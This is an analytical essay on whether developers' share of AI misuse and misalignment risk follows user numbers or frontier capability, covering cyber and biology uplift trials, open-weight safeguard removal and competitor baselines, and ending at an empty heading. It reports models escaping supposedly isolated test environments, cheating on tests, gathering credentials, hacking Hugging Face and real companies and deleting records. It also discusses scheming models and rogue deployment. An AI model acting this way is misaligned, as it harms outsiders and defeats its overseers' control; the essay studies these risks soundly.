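User counts assign most of the risk to OpenAI, while capability scores divide it almost evenly, except in the last column. If a dangerous ability appeared only above a certain score, and that score fell in the 3-point gap between the top two models, the company with the top model would be assigned all of the risk. Capability scores divide the risk evenly only if expected harm rises gradually with the score.

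The scores also describe the models at their most expensive settings. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5, another of Anthropic's models, scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost a tenth as much. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 takes about 44 minutes and costs $26.54 for an average task in the index. Few people with a free account are likely to get that much computation. Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are not using a model that performs at 62, so multiplying a company's users by its top score would exaggerate what those users can do.

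### Consumer apps and business customers

The two measures differ most in how they rank OpenAI against Anthropic. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users between August and late September, not far short of Claude's estimated total of perhaps 245 million. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, calls Claude uncompetitive as a consumer product. That seems too harsh for an app with so many users, but Anthropic does make most of its money from businesses. PitchBook estimated in June that they supplied 80% of its revenue.

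A count of people understates this kind of reach. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That is roughly $8 billion. Some of those customers may build Claude into products that millions of people use without opening Anthropic's app, and a regulator using Röttger and colleagues' method would add those people to Claude's total.

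Another 245 million users would raise Anthropic's share by users from 12% to 22%. Anthropic would still rank third, behind Google at 29%.

The same concentration could make a failure more serious. If Claude stopped working or began to misbehave, five companies spending an average of more than $1.6 billion each over nine months would presumably notice before most casual users. Revenue figures don't show what these companies use Claude for or how easily they could switch.

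### Companies that sell other developers' models

Microsoft's row in the table is almost blank, but the company plainly has reach. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. At the third quarter's rate, that is about $8 billion every three months. If those sales counted towards the reach of the three cloud companies instead, the revenue counted for Anthropic would drop from $17 billion to about $9 billion.

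Accounting differences also make developers' revenues harder to compare. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that Anthropic reports revenue gross, before subtracting what its distributors keep, while some competitors report it net. If the marketplaces kept 20% of each sale, Anthropic's net revenue for the quarter would be about $15.4 billion, a change too small to affect the comparison with its share of users. A bigger danger is counting the same sale twice, because Google might include what it earns from selling Claude in its own cloud revenue.

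A company that only distributes models has none of its own to score on frontier capability. The large cloud companies are harder to classify because they also develop models. Google has one of the best in the world, and Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that Ergo scores about as well as Anthropic's best model did six months earlier. Ranking Amazon by Ergo would place it well behind the frontier, although Amazon also sells access to Claude. If a risk depends on what customers can get from a company, the better model matters more, whoever built it, but only the company's own models count toward the risk it creates by training.

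### Laboratories without customers

The correlation between the two rankings is almost meaningless because Safe Superintelligence can't be ranked by capability. If we assume it has no outside users, it ranks sixth by reach. The correlation is then 0.66 if its model is the weakest of the six and −0.2 if its model is the strongest, and the public figures don't rule out either result.

Unreleased models also make the leading developers hard to rank. The 65 in the table understates Anthropic's frontier capability, because the company has a stronger unreleased model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score with private models before the public saw it. A ranking by public models might therefore be wrong even for the companies with the most data, if some hold back better models than others. Anthropic's lead could be larger than it looks, or OpenAI or Google could already have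 overtaken it with an unreleased model.

### Open-weight models

Moonshot could count the people using Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service until 4 November, when it published the model's weights. From then on anyone could run a copy without telling the company, so Moonshot could no longer measure the model's reach from its own records. Publishing the weights did not change the model's capability.

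Use of open-weight models is clearly large. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that runs such models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Google's API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 46 trillion a day. The dates are too far apart to calculate exact shares, but a single host of open-weight models seems to process tokens on the same scale as the largest developers.

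Fireworks' total covers models from many developers and leaves out every copy that companies run on their own machines. Dividing it among Moonshot, DeepSeek and the rest would require each host's records. Leaving these developers out of a calculation of shares would in effect give them a share of zero, which is certainly wrong. For now, it is more honest to report shares for the companies that can be counted and say that those shares exclude open-weight use.

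### What survives a change of method

OpenAI has more users than Anthropic under every count in the table, and it would still lead if the estimate for Claude were much too low. Claude's true total in May would have to be 2.7 times Sensor Tower's figure to equal Gemini's and 4.5 times to equal ChatGPT's. Using Google's own figure for Gemini in May would change ChatGPT's share from 55% to 49%, Gemini's from 33% to 40%, and Claude's from 12% to 11%.

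OpenAI's lead over Google is less secure. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry, reports that ChatGPT receives about a fifth as many search-like requests as Google does. If reach included everyone who sees an AI-written answer in an ordinary web search, Google could easily come first.

The ranking by capability is much more fragile. In late October, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index, and Moonshot fell from second place to fourth within four days. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded the scores from just before the change:

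| Date | Index version | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | 4.3 | Anthropic, 58 | Moonshot, 55 | OpenAI and Google, 53 | — |
| 27 October | 5 | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 | Google, 50 | Moonshot, 46 |
| 17 November | 5 | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI, 62 | Google, 60 | — |

Artificial Analysis revised the index because some of the old tests had become too easy and it wanted more private questions that developers couldn't train for. Kimi's fall may therefore mean that the earlier version overstated its capability. But under a levy based on capability, Moonshot would have owed quite different amounts depending on which version the regulator chose. Scores from different versions also can't be compared. Claude Fable 5.1 had 66 points at the start of September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026), but only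 53 by 23 October.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reverses the top two, ranking GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity. Swapping OpenAI and Anthropic in the calculation above, and leaving the others in place, would raise the correlation from 0.4 to 0.7. A rank correlation counts a 3-point lead the same as a 30-point lead, so it can change a lot when two models are nearly tied.

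Which developer leads also depends on the task. When version 5 of the index came out, five developers each had a model that led at least one of its nine tests. Kimi was best at tasks done by typing commands to a computer, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full was best at answering questions about long documents. But in both versions of the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all close to the frontier, and the gaps between them are small compared with the gaps in their user numbers.

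A developer's rank on either measure depends on the date. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped one AI index in late October, according to Rijo, and was third on Artificial Analysis' index less than three weeks later. Reach usually changes more slowly, but Similarweb, another firm that tracks app use, estimates that the mobile app for Anthropic's Claude grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later.

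Anthropic's revenue grew almost as fast, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A law that uses revenue from the previous calendar year, as California's does, would miss most of that growth. The delay doesn't matter for a $500 million threshold, which Anthropic had passed by mid-2025. But if a levy were divided among developers by revenue, the delay would make Anthropic's 2026 bill far too small.

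## Whether misuse risk follows the number of users or the best model

OpenAI has several times as many users as Anthropic, while Anthropic has the higher-scoring public model. Which company creates more misuse risk depends on how many people try to cause harm with each company's models, how much the models help them and how often safeguards stop them. For one developer, the calculation is:

Expected misuse harm = attackers with access × added chance of success × severity × fraction of attempts that safeguards fail to stop

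An uplift trial measures the added chance of success. Researchers have mostly studied these factors one at a time, so combining them into shares of risk goes beyond their work.

| Factor | Closest measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with access | Number of users | Attackers may be more common among one developer's users than another's |
| Added chance of success | Frontier capability | Attackers may not be able to get the developer's best model |
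| Severity | Frontier capability, in part | The damage also depends on the target |
| Fraction that safeguards fail to stop | Neither | Everything |

Suppose one user in 100,000 attempts a fraud, and each successful fraud costs the victim $10,000. Developer A then has 9,000 fraudsters among its users and developer B has 1,000. Both models can easily write a convincing message, so each adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Without safeguards, A's model causes $9 million of harm and B's causes $1 million, so each developer's share of the harm equals its share of users. If A's safeguards stop 90% of attempts and B's stop 50%, the harm falls to $900,000 and $500,000, and A's share drops from 90% to 64%.

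For a rare catastrophe, the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attackers multiplied by each one's chance of success. When that expected number is small, it is close to the probability of at least one success. If ten attackers each have a 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 1%.

### Fraud and ordinary intrusion

The best recent evidence on which models attackers use comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which in November 2026 reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed much of the increase to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are programs that let an AI model run an attack largely by itself. Security professionals originally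 used them to test their clients' defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

A cheap open-weight model is rarely the most capable model, and its developer rarely has the most users. On this evidence, neither measure is a good way to identify the companies whose models criminals use for ordinary intrusion.

The reason seems to be that these attacks don't require much ability. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. By early 2026 open-weight models could already do this sort of work. In an independent evaluation described by Lawfare, Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 was competitive with the leading American models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. An attacker who relies on old flaws loses little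 by using the weaker model.

Illegal resellers sell access to models that others run, probably including commercial ones, so part of the harm belongs to developers that never published any weights. A reseller with a handful of accounts could serve hundreds of criminals, but the developer would count only those accounts as users.

AI's main effect is to let each attacker do more, which a count of attackers also misses. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want. One criminal with an automated framework can try thousands of targets in the time it once took to try a few. For intrusion, the formula's first factor should therefore be the number of attempts. The volume of text a model processes may be a better guide to the number of attempts than its number of users,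 though most of that text is harmless.

The NCSC's post doesn't break attacks down by model, so it can't be used to calculate shares. It also reflects the attacks that organisations noticed, and current frameworks are easy to detect. Developers' threat reports can't provide these shares either. A company can look for misuse among its own accounts, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies of its models, and a company that looks hard will report more misuse than one that barely looks.

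The most capable models matter more for attacks that nobody has yet carried out. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned in December that progress at the frontier changes the risk for every organisation. Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test network contained no deliberately planted flaw. If criminals could use such models freely, they would no longer depend on victims who had neglected basic security. The institute had already warned in June that open models could soon match leading closed ones at hacking, as MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports.

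### What trials have found about biology

Biological weapons are the standard example of a rare harm with mass casualties. Researchers can't measure this risk by counting AI-assisted pandemics, so the evidence comes from trials that estimate how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. About half had only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers those companies use to block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

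The models may still have helped. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and people with AI got further through almost every stage. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, that would add about 2 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 9. Expected harm could therefore be zero or several times the central estimate.

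Tests on a computer gave a much clearer result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert results. Safeguards were in place this time, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

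Two explanations for the gap between results in the laboratory and on the computer lead to different forecasts. Laboratory work may depend on practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from such studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Alternatively, the models of mid-2025 may have given bad advice.

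Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence of bad advice from AI in the records of Hong and colleagues' trial. The original analysis implied that, at one important stage, 56 people with AI had prepared correctly but only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the practical step to as much as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that led to unworkable plans. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak add that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, worked on all three of these projects apart from the laboratory trial, so the projects are not fully independent of one another.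 Still, it would be unwise to assume that the 2025 laboratory result holds for today's models.

Trials that test each model separately could be used to divide the risk among developers, but the two large trials cannot, because participants could switch freely between companies' models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including one in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's performance by 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. If two rival developers had made these models and equal numbers of attackers used them, the added performance would be in the ratio 1.53 to 0.70, giving the developers 69% and 31% of the risk. This assumes that harm is proportional to performance in the trial, which is doubtful for an attack with many steps.

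User counts are a poor guide to the number of attackers in biological misuse. The review of biosecurity research suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. A developer with a million students and scientists among its customers might create more of this risk than one with a hundred million casual users, if the same fraction of trained people intend harm.

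### An attack that needs 12-hour ability

Suppose an attack is possible only with a model that can complete 12-hour tasks, and one user in a million wants to carry it out. Developer A then has 900 would-be attackers among its users, and Developer B has 100. A's model can complete only 8-hour tasks, so it doesn't help any of A's 900. B's model can complete 16-hour tasks and adds a 1% chance of success, but B's safeguards stop 95% of attempts. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is 100 × 1% × 5%, or 0.05. Developer C's model can complete 24-hour tasks, but no outsider can use it. B therefore accounts for all of the misuse risk, although it has neither the most users nor the best model.

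That changes if someone steals C's model. Suppose theft has a 5% chance each year, the stolen copy has no safeguards, and it adds a 1.5% chance of success because it can complete longer tasks. The result depends on what the thieves do with it:

| What happens to C's model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of theft | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% chance of theft, with one attacker using the copy | 0% | 99% | 1% |
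| 5% chance of theft, with 100 attackers using the copy | 0% | 40% | 60% |

If thieves would pass the model to 100 attackers, C's share of misuse risk exceeds B's once the annual chance of theft is above about 3.3%. The worse a developer's security, the more an unreleased model's frontier capability adds to misuse risk. C's 2,000 employees could also misuse the model, but if one person in a million is an attacker, they would add almost nothing to the risk. This comparison doesn't cover harm that a model causes without a malicious user.

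### The least protected adequate model

The example so far assumes that each attacker uses a model from a company they were already a customer of. In practice, A's 900 would-be attackers can also open accounts with B. If they all do, B's expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.05 to 0.5. They can also look for the model with the weakest safeguards among those good enough for the attack.

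Imagine a fourth developer, D, that publishes an open-weight model capable of 13-hour tasks. Its model adds only a 0.8% chance of success, but attackers can strip out whatever safeguards it has. B's stronger model gives them 0.05% after safeguards, a sixteenth as much. D's share rises quickly even if most attackers never find its model:

| Attackers who use D's model | Expected successful attacks | B's share | D's share |
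|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 1.25 | 36% | 64% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 4.25 | 6% | 94% |
| All 1,000 | 8 | 0% | 100% |

D may have few users and a model well behind C's, but it accounts for most of the misuse risk once a tenth of attackers switch to it. This is the best argument against measuring misuse risk by reach or frontier capability alone. It is also consistent with the NCSC's finding about cheap open models.

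*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) sets out some of this argument's limits. Attackers may not know which model is the riskiest, and may choose a famous one that is less capable. Switching can also be hard. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most criminals would have to rent machines to run it, and the owner might notice what they were doing. These obstacles keep some of the risk with the largest developers.

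The balance also changes for attacks that only a very capable model does well. In this example, only one attempt in 20 gets past B's safeguards, so B's model would have to be more than 20 times as useful as D's for attackers to do better with it. A gap that large is unlikely for writing a phishing email. It is more plausible for finding an unknown flaw in a well-protected system, where most models may fail completely.

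Attackers can also combine models, as the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did. If B's model could plan an attack but refused to write one dangerous part, and D's model could write that part but not plan the attack, the attacker would need both. The rule that Luo and colleagues use for smoking and asbestos would then give each developer half the responsibility, however many users each has.

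### How Moonshot weakened its own model

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how capability and safeguards can change together. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

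| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the obviously dangerous material reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI attributes the new model's gains to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, including programming. A model that is better at writing and repairing software will probably also be better at breaking it, so there is a limit to what a developer can achieve by leaving such material out.

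The effect on Moonshot's share depends on how attackers choose a model. If they split evenly between Kimi and DeepSeek's model, and harm is proportional to the test score, Moonshot's share of the risk from these two models falls only from 51% to 49%. If every attacker picks the open model with the highest score, Moonshot's share falls from 100% to zero.

The test also shows that a general capability score is a poor guide to a particular kind of misuse. V4.1 Flash did better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at exploiting flaws, even though it scores 32 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46.

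Someone who copies the model avoids any filter on Moonshot's website but still doesn't get the missing knowledge. This protection isn't permanent, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that such training can undo safety measures, and that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get around a model's refusals. The formula should count the missing knowledge once, as a lower chance of successful misuse. Counting it again as a safeguard would make Moonshot's share of risk too small.

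### When every developer points to its rivals

Moonshot made the cuts so that its model wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. This reasoning relies on a competitor baseline, which compares a new model's risk with the risk that rivals' models already create. Without the cuts, Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's model by about 5 points on the hacking test. As released, it scored about 5 points lower than DeepSeek's model, so by this comparison it added nothing to what attackers could already download.

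According to the open-weight framework, a release adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are cheaply available elsewhere, but most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with those alternatives. Reflection AI, an American developer, attempted this comparison for its first open-weight model, Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the release by its marginal risk and includes a small biology trial with Kimi K3 as the baseline.

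A baseline like this rises with every release. On Moonshot's hacking test, a developer that compared its model with Kimi K3 would have had to justify any score above 33.3%, while one that compares its model with V4.1 Flash only has to justify a score above 85.7%.

Companies with closed models also use competitor baselines. Williams and colleagues found them, explicitly or implicitly, in the safety frameworks of six companies as of October 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy at the time, which it has since rewritten, allowed a similar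 step because the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be small.

These clauses are sensible in principle, because an expensive safeguard may inconvenience honest users and protect nobody if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But before a company can rely on this reasoning, it has to establish that its rival's model is as capable as its own and that the rival's safeguards are weaker, even though companies keep some of their safeguards secret. Judging a rival's model is also likely to be harder than judging one's own, and Anthropic was still unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold when it released the model with stronger protections.

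A more basic problem is that every developer can make the same argument at once. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and each serves 20 of the 100 people who want to carry out some attack. An attacker succeeds 1% of the time without safeguards, and every developer's safeguards stop 95% of attempts. The expected number of successful attacks across all five developers is 0.05.

If one developer removes its safeguards and all 100 attackers move to its model, the expected number of attacks immediately rises to 1. The other four developers can then correctly say that removing their own safeguards would make no difference. If attackers never switch models, each removal adds 0.19, and the total reaches 1 only after all five developers have removed their safeguards. Each developer can still call its own contribution small. Williams and colleagues describe both patterns, a sudden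 race to the bottom after one company defects and a gradual rise that nobody notices.

Risk shares avoid this problem because they divide up the total risk. The Shapley value averages the risk each developer adds over every order in which the five could have removed their safeguards, which gives each a 20% share in both cases. A developer can no longer reduce its share by pointing out that the others had already removed their safeguards. The average ignores which company went first, though, and a regulator might reasonably want to assign that company a larger share, since its safeguards were still stopping attacks when it removed them.

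OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's would slow such a race, but OpenAI could still weaken them greatly if the rival had almost none. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. They also imagine five asbestos mines that all failed to protect the same worker. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even if precautions at any single mine would not have prevented the worker's disease.

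## Whether misalignment risk depends on release

Misalignment needs no attacker, so the number of people with access to a model is less clearly relevant than it is for misuse. If a misaligned model can do serious harm from inside its developer, where it writes code, runs research and helps train its successors, user numbers don't measure that risk at all. Developer C, whose model only its own staff can use, could then have the largest share. But if misaligned behaviour is very rare in any one conversation, a developer that handles billions of conversations will encounter it and a small one may not, so developer A would have most of the risk.

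### Harm from inside the company

In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and to keep some internal permanently, because automating AI research could put a company far ahead of its rivals. An internal system may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get.

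Their main concern is that a company might give research work to a scheming model, one that secretly and strategically pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Such a model might write training code or take over some of the work of safety researchers. The work would give it computing power and access to other systems, and if it helped train its successor, it might influence the successor's aims. All of this could happen without the model being released to customers. The successor could still be released later, so a fault that began inside the company might eventually reach millions of users.

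In 2025 this was mostly a prediction, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged how little anyone outside the companies knew about internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provided some of the missing evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated, and METR examined the capabilities, alignment and monitoring of their best internal models. It concluded that the companies' internal agents were plausibly able to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing, and plausibly had a reason to do so, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A plausible ability to start a minimal rogue deployment is far from a catastrophe, but the finding concerns models used inside companies and doesn't depend on how many customers those companies have.

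### How much research AI already does

The danger that Stix and colleagues describe grows with how much research a company hands over to its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how far this has gone. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

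METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If the pace of progress has doubled, AI accounts for about 40% of all current progress. The estimated pace is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

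Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
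2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If Cotra's estimate is right, people have roughly a tenth as much time as before to check each piece of work, unless AI does some of the checking. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

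Fast research isn't evidence of misalignment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, although it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The assessment does show that a misaligned model at Anthropic would now have plenty of opportunity to influence its successors.

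It also shows how poorly outsiders can measure this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator relying on published figures would therefore struggle to estimate this part of any developer's share.

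### Harm to outsiders during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in computing environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got online, broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

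Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers, and 93% of the problems they discussed with each other were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Anthropic has reported four incidents of its own, also during hacking exercises. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did |
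|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, took user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

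Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it.

These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers, so a measure that gives C a share of zero is wrong for misalignment. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the developers had asked for hacking and had switched off some of the usual safeguards, which makes this sort of harm much more likely than in ordinary research. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's case comes closer to what Stix and colleagues fear, because some agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might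 be useful to the group.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The argument for reach starts from the fact that models are used far more than they are tested. A typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send the most popular models billions of prompts a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict from a small test what will happen in a much larger number of conversations.

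A model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one if someone sends it again. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, of the kind that the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer to each prompt, either by sending the prompt many times or by calculating it from the probabilities the model gives to particular words.
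3. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). Plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to find one that bad, the scores lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. With logarithms to base ten, −log p has dropped from 6 to 4, so the fraction is two-thirds. The forecast then continues as follows:

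| Number of prompts | −log p | Chance of harm from the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find nothing wrong with this model, but a million prompts would probably include one that produces a harmful answer in about 1 of every 15 attempts.

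Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by running larger tests. In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

They also tested misaligned choices, which are more relevant here. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind that might make a model act as a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler statistical method. The average error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

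These results support the claim that wide use brings out behaviour that testing misses, but a multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act. The larger tests were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, far short of the scale of real use. The method also assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the test, which would not hold for a scheming model that behaved well until it had a real opportunity.

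### Twenty failures a day

Suppose each company's model does something seriously misaligned once in every 100 million conversations. If A's users have 2 billion conversations a day and B's have 50 million, A's model fails 20 times a day and B's fails once every two days. A accounts for about 98% of the failures, and B's model would have to fail 40 times as often per conversation to cause as many. A test of 100,000 conversations would have only a 0.1% chance of catching the problem in either model.

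The answer changes if one failure is enough to cause an irreversible disaster. What matters then is the chance of at least one failure:

| Period | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 57% | 2% |
| One day | Almost 100% | 39% |
| One week | Almost 100% | 97% |

Both models would almost certainly fail within a couple of weeks, so A's much larger reach would make the disaster happen only a few days sooner. Reach matters more for failures so rare that they may never happen, even with A. At one failure per trillion conversations, the chance of at least one in a year is about 52% for A and 2% for B.

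These calculations depend on how often a model runs rather than how many customers it has. Developers run their own models on a huge scale. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of model activity, including tests and training. At one failure per 100 million, a collection that size would contain about five failures even if no customers were involved. If C's 2,000 employees each had 50 conversations a day with its model, it would fail about once in three years. If C also ran the model 50 million times a day in training and research, it would fail as often as B's.

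The failure rate also depends on the model's task. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million records. But six of those runs were among roughly 141,000 records from hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 23,500. A developer with few users could still create many chances of failure if it used its models mainly for dangerous work.

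### The GPT-4o update

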